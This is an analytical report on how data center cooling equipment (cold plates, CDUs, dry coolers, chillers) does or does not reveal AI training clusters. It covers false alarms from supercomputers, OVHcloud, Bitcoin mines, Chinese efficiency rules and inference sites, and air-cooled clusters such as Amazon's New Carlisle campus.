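where $T_{\text{supply}}$ is the temperature of the coolant sent to the racks, and $A_{\text{CDU}}$ and $A_{\text{cooler}}$ are the approaches of the CDU and the dry cooler. nVent's operating point for GB200 racks has building water at 41°C and coolant at 45°C, so the CDU's approach is 4°C. The table assumes 8°C for the dry cooler, though owners can get a smaller figure by paying for larger machines.

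| What the water cools | Building water | Warmest outdoor air for dry coolers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racks with coolant at 45°C | 41°C | 33°C |
| Racks with coolant at 40°C | 36°C | 28°C |
| Racks with coolant at 35°C | 31°C | 23°C |
| Air-cooled hall with a mild loop | 20°C | 12°C |
| Air-cooled hall with a traditional loop | 7°C | −1°C |

With 45°C water, dry coolers would be enough nearly all year in northern Europe and most of the year in Virginia, where summer afternoons can pass 33°C. With a traditional 7°C loop, they would work only in freezing weather, so the building needs chillers. Warmer water also allows smaller dry coolers. Haddon (2026), in *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?*, reports an estimate from the technology chief of DCX, a liquid cooling company, that raising the temperature from 35°C to 45°C could cut spending on heat-rejection components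 by a third in places like northern Virginia.

However, the air around the machines can be hotter than the forecast. Regnery says that when about 100 chillers release heat together, the air right around them can be up to 30°F (17°C) warmer than the air a short distance away. A large bank of dry coolers would have a similar problem, which would use up much of the margin in the table.

A cooling tower can get water colder than a dry cooler can, and in dry climates the difference is large. So a site with towers can often turn its chillers off in weather too warm for dry coolers alone.

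According to Rahkonen, cold-plate systems typically leave 5 to 30% of the heat for air to remove, and sometimes as much as half. Vera Rubin racks are fully liquid-cooled, but a hall of them may also contain air-cooled storage and network equipment. An owner can run a warm loop for the chips and a separate cold one for everything else, but the cold one will need chillers in most climates.

### Nvidia's claim about chillers

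Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show on January 5, 2026, that Vera Rubin takes in water at 45°C, and that at this temperature "no water chillers are necessary for data centers" (Gray, *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Has Chilling Effect on HVAC Industry*, 2026). Investors reacted the next day, and shares fell 6.2% at Johnson Controls, 7.5% at Modine and 2.5% at Trane (Bloomberg, *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO's CES Talk*, 2026).

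Huang had said the temperature was the same as for the previous generation, and nVent's data sheet for the GB200 already listed coolant at 45°C. In 2024, an Nvidia engineer told a conference that water at this temperature meant "a dry cooler everywhere in the world", according to Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*.

Chiller makers disputed the conclusion more than the physics. Vertiv told Fierce Network that a 45°C design still needs equipment to release the heat, though it accepted that this might mean more dry coolers. Regnery said in February that every future design he had seen included a chiller, and described machines that can run as either a chiller or a dry cooler. Johnson Controls announced a chiller of up to 3.5 MW for warm-water cooling of GPUs (*Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). In March, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a gigawatt reference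 design for Rubin sites that uses 3 MW air-cooled chillers.

All of these companies want to keep selling chillers, so the views of operators and analysts carry more weight. Eric Williams of Compass, which builds data centers for large cloud companies, told Haddon that customers often choose cooler water for performance, consistency and lower risk, and have not consistently asked for hotter operation. Alex Cordovil, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, told Fierce Network that outside air alone could remove much of the heat in most of the United States, with chillers running only on the hottest days. He added that operators have preferred cooler GPUs because they can run at higher clock speeds, and that nobody wants a data center to fail in a heat wave.

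Nvidia has since made the more modest claim that dry coolers can reject the heat "for much of the year" and greatly reduce the need for refrigeration. Huang's statement fairly describes what the racks can tolerate in many climates, but it was too strong as a forecast of what owners will build. An observer can expect some new AI sites to have few or no chillers, but having a full set doesn't rule out that a site is used for AI.

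### Ranking the parts

The table ranks the parts by how much an observer who identified one would learn about the accelerators inside.

| Part | Tie to one accelerator model | Other buyers | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cold plate | Close: fits one chip and board | Inference sites and supercomputers with the same chip | No |
| Full set of rack couplings | Fairly close: the mix changes between racks | Inference sites and supercomputers with the same rack | No |
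| Rack manifold | Fits one rack standard over several generations | Anyone with racks of that standard | No |
| CDU of 2 MW or more | Loose: suits many dense racks | Supercomputers, large enterprise halls | Rarely |
| Smaller CDU | None | Enterprises, owners of rear-door heat exchangers | No |
| Secondary piping | None | Other liquid-cooled halls, factories | No |
| Dry cooler | None, but warm coolant makes it practical | Industry, data centers in cold places | Yes |
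| Chiller or cooling tower | None | Offices, hospitals, universities, other data centers | Usually |

The order broadly supports the rule, but visibility rises abruptly at the wall of the building rather than gradually from the chip outwards. An observer with only satellite images can therefore use only the bottom two rows.

Dry coolers can be more revealing than their place in the table suggests. Servers are usually meant to take in air at 18 to 27°C, which dry coolers can't provide during a Texas summer. If a large site there had dry coolers but no chillers or cooling towers, its computers would have to tolerate unusual heat, and direct-to-chip cooling would be a likely explanation. The computers could also be air-cooled servers run warm, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the largest cloud companies typically run their own air-cooled servers on intake air above 30°C, and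 sometimes above 40°C.

### Two halls of 100 MW

Comparing the equipment for two halls with the same IT power shows how much of the difference is visible from outside. One is full of accelerators and the other runs general cloud software. The comparison uses these assumptions:

- Each hall has 100 MW of IT power, all of which becomes heat. The lists leave out spare units and the heat from pumps, cooling fans and electrical losses.
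- In the accelerator hall, GB300 racks take 90 MW. Each puts 118 kW into liquid and 18 kW into air, as in Lenovo's version. Air-cooled storage and network racks take the other 10 MW.
- One CDU serves 12 GB300 racks, the limit CoolIT gives, and the coolant flows at 1.2 liters a minute per kilowatt, as in nVent's GB200 design.
- The cloud hall is entirely air-cooled and uses chilled water. Its racks draw 17.5 kW each, the middle of the 15 to 20 kW range that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call typical of modern cloud sites. The storage and network racks in the accelerator hall draw the same.
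- Each fan wall removes 550 kW, and each air-cooled chiller or dry cooler removes 2 MW.
- The owner of the accelerator hall either cools everything with chillers or uses dry coolers for the liquid loop and chillers for the air. The second choice assumes a climate mild enough for dry coolers to work alone.

| Equipment | Accelerator hall | Cloud hall |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 662 GB300 racks and about 570 others | about 5,700 |
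| Chips under cold plates | about 47,700 GPUs and 23,800 CPUs | none |
| Tray couplings | about 35,700 (two per tray) | none |
| Rack manifolds | 662 pairs | none |
| CDUs | 56 | none |
| Flow in secondary piping | about 94,000 liters per minute | none |
| Fan walls | 40 | 182 |
| Chillers | 50, or 11 with warm water | 50 |
| Dry coolers | none, or 40 with warm water | none |
| Outdoor units in total | 50 or 51 | 50 |

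In the accelerator hall, liquid carries 78% of the heat. That figure relies on a guess that GB300 racks account for 90 MW, but it is close to the split of 80% liquid and 20% air that Compass now designs for.

The two lists differ on almost every indoor line but have practically the same number of outdoor units. If the accelerator hall uses cold water, the outdoor lists are identical, but if it uses warm water, dry coolers replace 39 of the 50 chillers. An observer might notice this change at the power connection as well as in the yard. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a 2 MW chiller that draws 500 kW at 35°C outside, so removing 39 of them would save almost 20 MW, minus the power used by the dry coolers' fans and pumps.

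Replacing the GB300 with Vera Rubin would change the number of racks more than the cooling plant. Each Vera Rubin rack draws 227 kW, so 90 MW would supply only 396 of them. At seven racks per CDU, the site would need 57 CDUs instead of 56. The air-cooled load would fall to about 10 MW, so five chillers and 45 dry coolers would be enough for a warm-water site, the same total of 50 outdoor units as before.

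The most important assumption is that the cloud hall uses chilled water. If its owner cooled it with outside air instead, as Microsoft and Meta do in many of their buildings, the last column would have no chillers and the two sites would look quite different from above. When both sites have chillers, the clearest difference is building size. The accelerator hall has about a fifth as many racks, so its owner could fit the same 50 outdoor units around a much smaller hall.

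## What else uses liquid cooling?

Supercomputer centers, Bitcoin miners and a large European cloud company also buy cold plates and CDUs, so an observer who finds them in a building can't assume it is an AI training cluster. The most common source of false alarms is probably the many owners of accelerators who use this equipment but will never train a frontier model.

### How many data centers have it

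The best public figures come from surveys of the people who run data centers. In Uptime Institute's spring 2025 survey, 22% of the 512 who answered a question about cooling types said their organization used direct liquid cooling in its data centers. The institute's definition covers both cold plates and immersion, in which servers sit in a tank of fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. Uptime Institute's *Fewer operators cite sustainability as DLC driver* (2025) reports that 18% of 388 respondents to the same survey already used liquid cooling. Uptime Institute's *2026 Cooling Systems Survey* (2026) repeated the survey a year later with 1,034 respondents, but its results are available only to subscribers.

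In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 24% of respondents reported having at least one rack of 30 kW or more in their data center, up from 19% in 2025. Most of the increase came from racks above 50 kW.

| What the institute asked about | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Types of cooling the organization uses (2025) | 512 | 22% use direct liquid cooling |
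| Progress in adopting liquid cooling (2025) | 388 | 18% use it, 62% are considering it |
| Densest rack in the data center (2026) | 676 | 24% at 30 kW or more, 13% at 50 kW or more |
| Most common rack density in the data center (2026) | 679 | 6% at 30 kW or more, 3% at 50 kW or more |

A frontier cluster on Nvidia's recent racks fills whole halls at more than 100 kW a rack, so a site's most common rack density is a better guide than its densest rack. Few sites resemble a frontier cluster by that measure. Many of the 24% may have only a few dense racks in an otherwise ordinary building.

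The 22% also overstates the share of buildings with liquid cooling, because the question was about organizations. If every organization ran five data centers, and those with liquid cooling had it in only one, 22% of organizations would mean about 4% of buildings.

The cooling survey also had few respondents from cloud and hosting providers (3%) or from China (2%, or about 20 people). Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) reports somewhat higher shares for the general survey of 2026, with 6% of its 801 operators at cloud, hosting or online software companies and 9% in China. But both surveys count a respondent from a company with gigawatts of accelerators the same as one from a bank with a single server hall. They therefore give a rough idea of how many organizations use liquid cooling, but are a poor guide to how many megawatts it cools.

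Another survey gives much higher figures. Liu (2026), in *Data center infrastructure is rapidly evolving to meet AI workload demands*, describes a 451 Research panel of 985 people who make decisions about their organizations' computing. Among those running AI, 36% used ordinary cold plates, 42% used cold plates in which the coolant boils, and 49% used immersion tanks in which the fluid boils. It seems unlikely that boiling immersion is more common than the ordinary cold plates in Nvidia's own racks, so some respondents may have misunderstood the options. Even if the figures are accurate, they describe only organizations that run AI, so they don't contradict Uptime Institute's.

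Dense racks aren't necessarily used for AI either. In a 2026 survey, 59% of 648 respondents named enterprise applications such as databases as a driver of the densest racks in their data center, and 27% named scientific and engineering computing. Few of those databases can need liquid cooling, since three quarters of respondents had no racks of 30 kW or more. Donnellan and colleagues found that scientific computing and AI training were the leading uses of racks above 50 kW.

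### Supercomputers

Scientific computing is the oldest of these uses and the most similar to AI training. Davis (2025) points out in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow* that engineers developed today's cold plates and immersion tanks for supercomputers. Supercomputers and AI training clusters both pack powerful chips closely together and run long jobs with no user waiting for a reply.

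A supercomputer can need a large liquid cooling plant without having any accelerators. Japan's Fugaku, which ranked as the world's fastest computer from 2020 to 2022, has about 159,000 water-cooled general-purpose processors and draws roughly 30 MW at full load. The same power would run about 250 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, or 18,000 GPUs. That would be a substantial AI cluster, but tiny compared with a site like Abilene, which has about a million H100-equivalents.

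False alarms from supercomputers are manageable, because few supercomputers are as large as Fugaku and their owners, mostly governments and universities, usually announce them unless they are for military or intelligence use. A supercomputer full of GPUs is only partly a false alarm, since its owner could use it to train a large model.

### OVHcloud's ordinary servers

OVHcloud, a French cloud company, provides the best evidence that liquid cooling doesn't require dense racks. It has put water-cooled metal blocks on its server processors since 2003, long before large AI models existed. The water carries the heat to dry coolers outdoors, and the company uses no refrigeration.

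These are mostly conventional servers. OVHcloud (2026) advertises its latest range for websites, databases, online games and blockchain software. The company operates more than 500,000 servers in 46 data centers and presents water cooling as its standard approach, though some of the servers may not be water-cooled.

A company like OVH can need little power. The *OVH Groupe SA 2025 Sustainability Report* lists electricity consumption of 516 gigawatt-hours for the year, an average of 59 MW for the whole group. Spread evenly, that is 1.3 MW per data center and about 120 watts per server.

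In October 2025, OVHcloud (2025) described a new design with cold plates, CDUs that each serve several rows of racks, and dry coolers. The first room at its Roubaix site holds nearly 60 racks and 2,000 servers, or about 33 servers per rack. If each server draws the company's average power, a rack uses only about 4 kW. New servers probably draw more, but air could easily cool racks using several times 4 kW.

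OVHcloud chose liquid cooling to save electricity and water, not because air cooling was inadequate. Its sites have the same sequence of equipment as a warm-water AI site, including dry coolers without chillers. An observer could correctly infer direct-to-chip cooling from that outdoor plant but would be wrong to infer accelerators. The site's power draw would be a better clue, since a gigawatt campus at full load draws over 700 times as much as an average OVHcloud data center.

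### A Bitcoin mine with AI-sized plant

Bitcoin mines are halls of specialized chips that perform the calculations behind the cryptocurrency. Some of the largest use as much power as a large AI site, so power use doesn't help tell the two apart.

Hut 8 began operating a mining facility called Vega in Texas in June 2025 (Hut 8, 2025). The single building covers about 15,000 square meters and has 205 MW of electrical capacity. All its mining servers use direct-to-chip cooling, and each rack can draw up to 180 kW, more than a GB200 rack draws. The cooling system has 96 modules that circulate about 454,000 liters of water and glycol.

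The rest of the specification is consistent with the announced figure of 205 MW. Each server performs up to 860 trillion Bitcoin calculations a second and uses 13 joules per trillion, so it draws about 11.2 kW. The building can hold 17,280 servers, which would draw 193 MW in total. Multiplying by Hut 8's PUE of 1.06 gives 205 MW. Each cooling module must then handle about 2 MW, the same as Google's Deschutes CDU.

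With 193 MW, an AI company could run about 1,600 GB200 racks with 116,000 GPUs. Vega could therefore be mistaken for an AI training cluster, because it is nearly the right size and has the right rack density and type of cooling. An observer would have to identify it by other evidence, such as the chips, the owner or the company's announcements. Anyone able to inspect the cold plates could also tell that they were made for a mining server.

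Other miners use immersion. Riot Platforms has 400 MW of immersion-cooled capacity at its Corsicana site in Texas, part of a planned gigawatt. Riot's *Rockdale* describes a second Texas campus with 700 MW, where some buildings use immersion and others use air. Immersion involves no cold plates, but the heat still has to go outdoors, so you can't reliably tell it from cold-plate cooling in satellite images.

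A mine can also turn into an AI site. *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease at Rockdale*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes a 20-year lease of 191 MW of IT power to an unnamed leading frontier AI lab. Riot expects to deliver the first 96 MW in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. The chip designer AMD has a separate lease at Rockdale. Anyone who had ruled out Rockdale because it was a mine would need to include it again.

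Hut 8 has the same possibility in mind. One of its executives called Vega's design "particularly relevant for AI training", because training can run with less backup equipment in exchange for speed and lower cost. But the company wants to sell the design, and has so far used it for a mine.

### China's efficiency rules

In China, data center owners have a legal reason to consider liquid cooling regardless of what their computers do. The government limits PUE, and liquid cooling can lower it by letting them use warmer water and run chillers less.

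The Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, an action plan for greener data centers, aimed to bring the national average power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.5 by the end of 2025. That goal alone put little pressure on owners, because the average had already fallen to 1.48 by the end of an earlier three-year plan, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*.

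The limits on new buildings are stricter. Uptime Institute's *China* (2025) gives a target below 1.3 for new large data centers and 1.25 or lower for those in the national computing hubs. Operators in key regions need to meet the targets to get approval and a license. ZTE sells liquid cooling, and its white paper *中兴通讯液冷技术白皮书* lists limits for new projects in Beijing that tighten from 1.3 to 1.15 as their energy use rises. At 1.15, cooling and all other overhead can use only 15 watts for every 100 watts of computing.

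Existing sites face pressure too. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案* provides for higher electricity prices from 2026 for data centers with a PUE above 1.35. The plan covers sites that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of only 570 kW, so it applies to buildings far too small for a frontier cluster. It also offers grants for energy-saving work.

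This reason for using liquid predates the AI boom. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Innovative data centre cooling technologies in China* (2021) promoted liquid cooling as a way to cut electricity bills, noise and PUE. In June 2023, China's three big telecom carriers said they planned to try it in 10% of new data center projects in 2024 and hoped to reach 50% in 2025.

About 10% of the units in one large purchase were liquid-cooled. *第一份额中标电信弹性 DC 舱项目，液冷应用加速推进* (Ma, 2024), a broker's note, describes a China Telecom tender for 3,200 modular data center units for 2024 and 2025, about 323 of them liquid-cooled. The tender shows that a carrier was buying liquid cooling in bulk, but not whether it planned to put accelerators in those units.

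It is hard to say how many Chinese sites use liquid only to comply with the rules, since owners have other ways to do so. Horinger, home to the Huawei campus, has an average temperature of about 6°C, and its data centers mainly use outside air and evaporation to meet the targets. Uptime Institute reports that the choice between air, liquid and a mixture inside these buildings depends on rack density. Liquid cooling at Horinger is therefore still some evidence of dense racks. It would be weaker evidence in Guangdong, where the average temperature is nearly 23°C and outside air helps much less in meeting the limit, which ZTE gives as 1.3 for new data centers.

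AI also accounts for much of the new construction the rules cover. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI build-out forces a rapid shift to liquid cooling* attributes the shift to both hot chips and PUE targets, and reports that China has built 42 clusters in the 10,000-accelerator class. *Global Data Centers Enter Liquid Cooling Era as AI Demand Surges* (zhangxinyue, 2025) quotes an executive at the research firm IDC as saying that new demand for computing in China comes almost entirely from AI. If so, most new liquid-cooled halls in China probably contain accelerators. But a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have only about a hundredth of Abilene's capacity, even if each chip matched an H100.

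### AI that isn't frontier training

Most AI computing worldwide belongs to this middle group, which has the right chips but isn't training a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that chips enter use three months after sale. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of these, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three labs used 20 to 30% of the world total across a range of assumed delays.

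Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing, but their frontier labs use only part of it. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its GPUs to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI guesses that the two labs use around 15% of the world total, which brings the five developers' combined share to less than half. The group calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work, but the conclusion would hold even if they were moderately wrong.

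Other companies use the rest to develop smaller models, run freely available ones, generate images and video, or work on biology and robotics. The frontier developers' share overstates frontier training, because it includes research and the computing used to answer users' questions. These estimates make it likely that an accelerator picked at random is not training a frontier model, but they don't directly give the share of liquid-cooled sites that train one, because they also cover air-cooled chips.

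Large accelerator sites could become much more likely to belong to frontier developers, though not necessarily to be training models. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world total and keep growing at those rates. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

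Ordinary organizations are also adding smaller AI systems. Uptime Institute (2025) found that roughly a third of data center operators already did some AI training or inference, much of it "early stage and cautious". Uptime Institute's *No single hosting model dominates AI training* (2026) reported that more organizations were training AI, in several types of facility. A bank that adapts an existing model to its own documents may count as training AI and need a few dense racks, but its system is far smaller than a frontier training cluster.

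Inference is now as common a reason as training for installing dense racks. In the 2026 survey, 21% of respondents named each as a reason for their densest racks, up from 14% for inference in 2025. The survey counts respondents rather than chips, so it doesn't show that inference and training use equal amounts of computing.

A site's use can also change while its cooling plant stays the same. Epoch AI reports that xAI agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 site, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. An observer could not have learned about the new tenant, or what it planned to run, from the cooling plant.

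### Can the plant separate training from inference?

Users wait for answers during inference, so the owner of an inference site might want more backup cooling than the owner of a training site. Davis explains that a training run can survive hardware failures because the software regularly saves its progress at a checkpoint. If some servers stop, the run can continue from there without the immediate loss of revenue that a failure in a business system can cause. The owner of a training site could therefore save money by leaving out spare pumps, CDUs and chillers.

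Engineers use N to mean the amount of equipment needed to carry the full load. The table applies the usual levels of backup to a 100 MW site with 2 MW chillers. It also shows the level of backup cooling that operators most commonly reported in 2026.

| Backup level | Spare equipment | Chillers at a 100 MW site | Share of 626 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | None | 50 | 4% |
| N+1 | One unit | 51 | 52% |
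| N+2 | Two units | 52 | 17% |
| 2N | A complete second set | 100 | 27% |

Only 4% of operators report having no spare cooling, so a site without any would be unusual, but it would be hard to identify. An observer would need to know the site's load to within 2% to tell 50 necessary chillers from 49 and a spare. Large sites often add a spare to each group of machines instead, which makes the difference bigger but still small. A full second set would be easier to notice, but 100 chillers could be two full sets for a 100 MW site or a single set for a 200 MW site with no spares.

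Even a correct count wouldn't show whether a site is used for training. Bitcoin mines can also run with little backup, as Vega's owner says. An inference company can send requests to another building when one fails, and Davis notes that cloud platforms commonly have software for this. But the owner of a training site may still want spares because idle accelerators are expensive, or because it expects to use the site for inference later.

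Thermal buffering is the other candidate. If the chillers stop, the coolant absorbs heat for a while before it gets too warm. Provided the pumps keep running, the time available is

$$t = \frac{\rho \, c_p \, V \, \Delta T}{Q}$$

where $V$ is the volume of coolant, $\Delta T$ is how much it can safely warm, $Q$ is the heat load, and $\rho$ and $c_p$ are the coolant's density and specific heat. Vega's 454,000 liters would take less than 100 seconds to warm by 10°C at full load. An owner who wanted ten minutes for a 100 MW hall would need about 1,400 cubic meters of water, enough to fill a tank 10 meters across and 18 meters tall.

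A tank that size could be visible from outside, so looking for one is more useful in practice than counting spares. A site without a tank might run work that is easier to interrupt, which would fit training or mining slightly better than a business service. But this is weak evidence, because a training site's owner might install a tank to protect the chips while chillers restart, and an inference site's owner might put backup power on the chillers instead. No known feature of the cooling plant reliably distinguishes training from inference.

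### Will ordinary servers follow?

Liquid cooling would become a much weaker sign of AI if ordinary servers used it too. In January 2026, Uptime Institute's *Liquid cooling will not outgrow its high-density niche* predicted that they wouldn't. It argued that manufacturers had concentrated on the highest performance for AI training hardware and done little about the problems that put off other buyers.

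Davis describes several of these problems with liquid cooling. It mixes the responsibilities of the people who run the building and those who run the computers. One cooling failure can stop several servers, and staff have less time to react before the servers overheat. Cloud companies can move work elsewhere when that happens, but most enterprises would have to redesign their software first. In the 2025 cooling survey, which let respondents choose up to two main barriers, operators and suppliers most often named a lack of standards (39%), cost (38%) and reliability (35%).

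Owners of ordinary racks also have little reason to accept the trouble of liquid cooling. Donnellan and colleagues expect most new racks of 16 to 32 general-purpose servers to settle at around 10 kW, or roughly 300 to 600 watts a server. Air can easily remove 10 kW of heat from a rack.

The argument for wider use of liquid cooling is that general-purpose processors are also becoming hard to cool with air. ZTE put the maximum power of these processors at 300 to 400 watts when it wrote, and argues that air cooling is struggling to keep up. ASHRAE expected thin servers to become hard to cool with air in this range. Owners can keep using air by buying taller servers or putting fewer in each rack, as they did with the H100, and most have more floor space to spare than an AI company. But a company that wants many powerful processors in a small hall might find liquid cheaper.

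Market forecasts look much more bullish than Uptime Institute, but they measure different things:

- China Post Securities' *产业和政策双轮驱动，数据中心液冷进入高景气发展阶段* (2024) cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that liquid cooling's share in data centers would rise from about 13% in 2023 to 33% in 2030.
- GMT8 Press' *AI data centers will implement large-scale adoption of liquid cooling technology* (2025) relays an estimate by the research firm TrendForce of 14% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, but only for AI data centers.
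- Nautilus Data Technologies' *Five Things the 2026 Liquid Cooling Report Tells Us* gives 35% of new deployments in 2025 and projects 55% by the end of 2026. Nautilus sells cooling systems.

All three could be right even if ordinary servers stay air-cooled, because AI makes up a growing part of what companies build, and that alone can raise liquid cooling's share of the market steeply. The forecasts would contradict Uptime Institute only if they showed growth in liquid cooling among conventional data centers, and none of these figures separates those out.

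Uptime Institute has the better argument for the next few years. Its surveys show that most operators still have racks that air can cool, and 69% of respondents in 2025 named rack density as a main reason to adopt liquid cooling, compared with 22% for sustainability. OVHcloud uses liquid cooling for ordinary servers, but it designs and builds its own and has had more than 20 years to work out the problems, while most enterprises buy standard machines.

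Conventional sites may still install some liquid cooling equipment. In 2026, about 70% of operators planned to build or upgrade space for high-density computing within a year. Some will install CDUs for a small AI system or in case they need one later. The number of buildings with some liquid cooling could therefore grow quickly while most of their servers remain air-cooled.

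## Which large AI clusters do without it?

The largest known exception is a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI ranks it second in the world by IT power, at 1,037 MW, and third by computing capacity, at 818,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon cools most of it with outside air, in buildings with no obvious cooling equipment around them.

### New Carlisle

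The campus runs on Trainium, an accelerator that Amazon designs. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the opening of the first seven buildings to June 2025. That October, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that 18 buildings were in use a year later.

Amazon says its data centers in St. Joseph County, which includes New Carlisle, use outside air as much as possible. They need no water for cooling from October to March, and only a few hours of it on an average day in the rest of the year. Anthropic uses the chips there for both training and inference. The project, which also has sites elsewhere, gave Anthropic more than five times the computing power it had used to train its previous models.

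Amazon's water use supports this account. AWS's *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 91.7 million liters withdrawn in the state in 2025. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so evaporating all of it would have removed an average of 7 MW of heat over the year. The first seven buildings have 398 MW of IT power. Even if they had run only for the last three months of 2025, at 70% of capacity, they would have given off an average of about 70 MW over the year. Evaporation therefore removed at most a tenth of the heat. Air-cooled chillers could have removed the rest without using water, but they would have been visible outdoors.

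Low rack density makes air cooling possible. Dividing 398 MW by 500,000 chips gives about 800 watts per chip, including its share of the networking and other equipment. A Trainium2 rack holds 32 chips, so it draws roughly 25 kW, which air can cool in a purpose-built hall. Amazon spreads a group of 64 closely linked chips over two racks, whereas Nvidia connects 72 GPUs inside one.

The buildings also look like ordinary cloud data centers. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as identical to that of AWS cloud sites from five years earlier. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) compares the Indiana campus with one that AWS designed in Virginia in 2021 and finds the buildings nearly the same. An observer could recognize the owner from the design, but the cooling would suggest a conventional data center. The best clue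 to the site's purpose would be its size.

New Carlisle is one of several examples. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted three AWS campuses in the final stages of construction for Anthropic, with a combined IT capacity of over 1.3 gigawatts.

### How much a search for outdoor plant would miss

Epoch AI says that few modern AI data centers lack a clear cooling footprint outside, but those that do can be very large. The first 16 buildings at New Carlisle lack one, and they account for 910 MW of the 4,419 MW of IT power at the five largest known AI data centers. An observer who looked only for outdoor cooling equipment would miss at least a fifth of the power at those five sites.

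This figure is rough because it depends on a single campus, and it may be too low for the world as a whole. Epoch AI's catalog covers an estimated 46% of global AI computing. Its analysts recognize data centers in satellite images partly by their cooling equipment, so sites without any are probably harder for them to find. However, they have learned what Amazon's buildings look like, and used the Indiana campus to confirm another in Mississippi.

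### What changes with Trainium3

In June 2026, Epoch AI's analysts reported cooling equipment under construction around two of the newer buildings at New Carlisle, 17 and 18. They estimate that the pair has 132,000 H100-equivalents on 127 MW, which is 38% more computing per megawatt than in the first 16 buildings. They project almost exactly the same ratio for buildings 19 to 32, where they assume Amazon will install Trainium3, so buildings 17 and 18 may hold Trainium3 too.

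Amazon planned to cool half of its Trainium3 servers with liquid but then sharply cut that share, according to supply chain sources in Lee and Hsiao's *Air cooling will dominate Trainium 3 rollout*. Many people had expected Amazon to move to liquid cooling. When the company first discussed Trainium3, an analyst said in Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip* that Amazon couldn't compete with Nvidia without reaching power densities that need liquid. The equipment beside buildings 17 and 18 could serve either air-cooled or liquid-cooled racks.

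Patel and colleagues described an air-cooled Trainium3 rack and a denser liquid-cooled one, and expected most Trainium3 chips installed in 2026 to go into the air-cooled version.

| Rack | Chips per rack | Chips in a closely linked group | Estimated rack power | Cooling of the accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 32 | 64 | 25 kW | Air |
| Trainium3 NL32x2 | 32 | 64 | 37 kW | Air |
| Trainium3 NL72x2 | 72 | 144 | 83 kW | Cold plates |

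The power figures for Trainium3 are rough estimates. Each chip does twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as a Trainium2, and Epoch AI's projections imply about 1.39 times as much computing per megawatt. Each chip would therefore account for about 1.44 times as much power, or 1.15 kW including its share of everything else. At that power, the 32-chip rack is within the range that air can cool in purpose-built halls, but the 72-chip rack is well above it.

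Amazon's main reason for staying with air cooling seems to be speed. Patel and colleagues argue that a shortage of halls ready for liquid cooling is delaying other companies, while AWS can keep using a building design it already knows. It can also fill those buildings with either Trainium chips or ordinary servers, which reduces the risk of building the wrong kind of facility.

They also argue that air cooling can use less electricity than liquid cooling, although many people in the industry assume otherwise. Many new sites run one water loop for both their air-cooled and liquid-cooled equipment, and that water has to be kept so cool that the site needs chillers on hot days. They estimate that this raises a site's peak PUE from about 1.2 to 1.5. With a 100 MW grid connection, the owner could then run 67 MW of computers instead of 83 MW. A site with a separate warm loop for its chips could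 avoid much of this increase, so air's advantage over common designs may not extend to the best ones.

Amazon does need liquid cooling for some chips. In Amazon's account of its direct-to-chip system, cooling manager Dave Klusas says the company has "crossed a threshold" at which liquid is the cheaper way to remove heat from its densest AI hardware. His team designed the system, including its own CDU, so that AWS could install it only where needed and avoid the cost elsewhere. Patel and colleagues expect the larger group of linked chips in the liquid-cooled Trainium3 rack to speed up inference for models with more than 4 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

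Other companies may soon be able to run very large air-cooled clusters without renting from AWS. Amazon's chief executive has said the company will sell Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). Buyers would still need a hall with enough airflow.

### Air-cooled GPU clusters

Companies have trained leading models on air-cooled Nvidia GPUs too. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on up to 16,000 H100s in air-cooled servers. Meta noticed that training speed varied by 1 to 2% over the day because the GPUs adjusted their clock speeds in the midday heat. Nvidia lists 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, so 16,000 H100s would draw about 20 MW. The training run was one of the largest of its time, but 20 MW is less than 2% of Abilene's present capacity.

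Owners could keep using air cooling with the next chips. The H200 has the same 700-watt limit as the H100 and fits the same type of server. AWS rents out B200 servers that use its existing air cooling, and reserves liquid cooling for the 72-GPU GB200 racks.

Someone could build a much larger air-cooled cluster from these parts. At 32 GPUs and 56 kW a rack, 100,000 B300s would fill about 3,100 racks and draw 175 MW. The same number of GPUs would fit in about 1,400 liquid-cooled GB300 racks. Most owners would probably prefer the denser racks, but one who wanted to avoid attention could choose air cooling.

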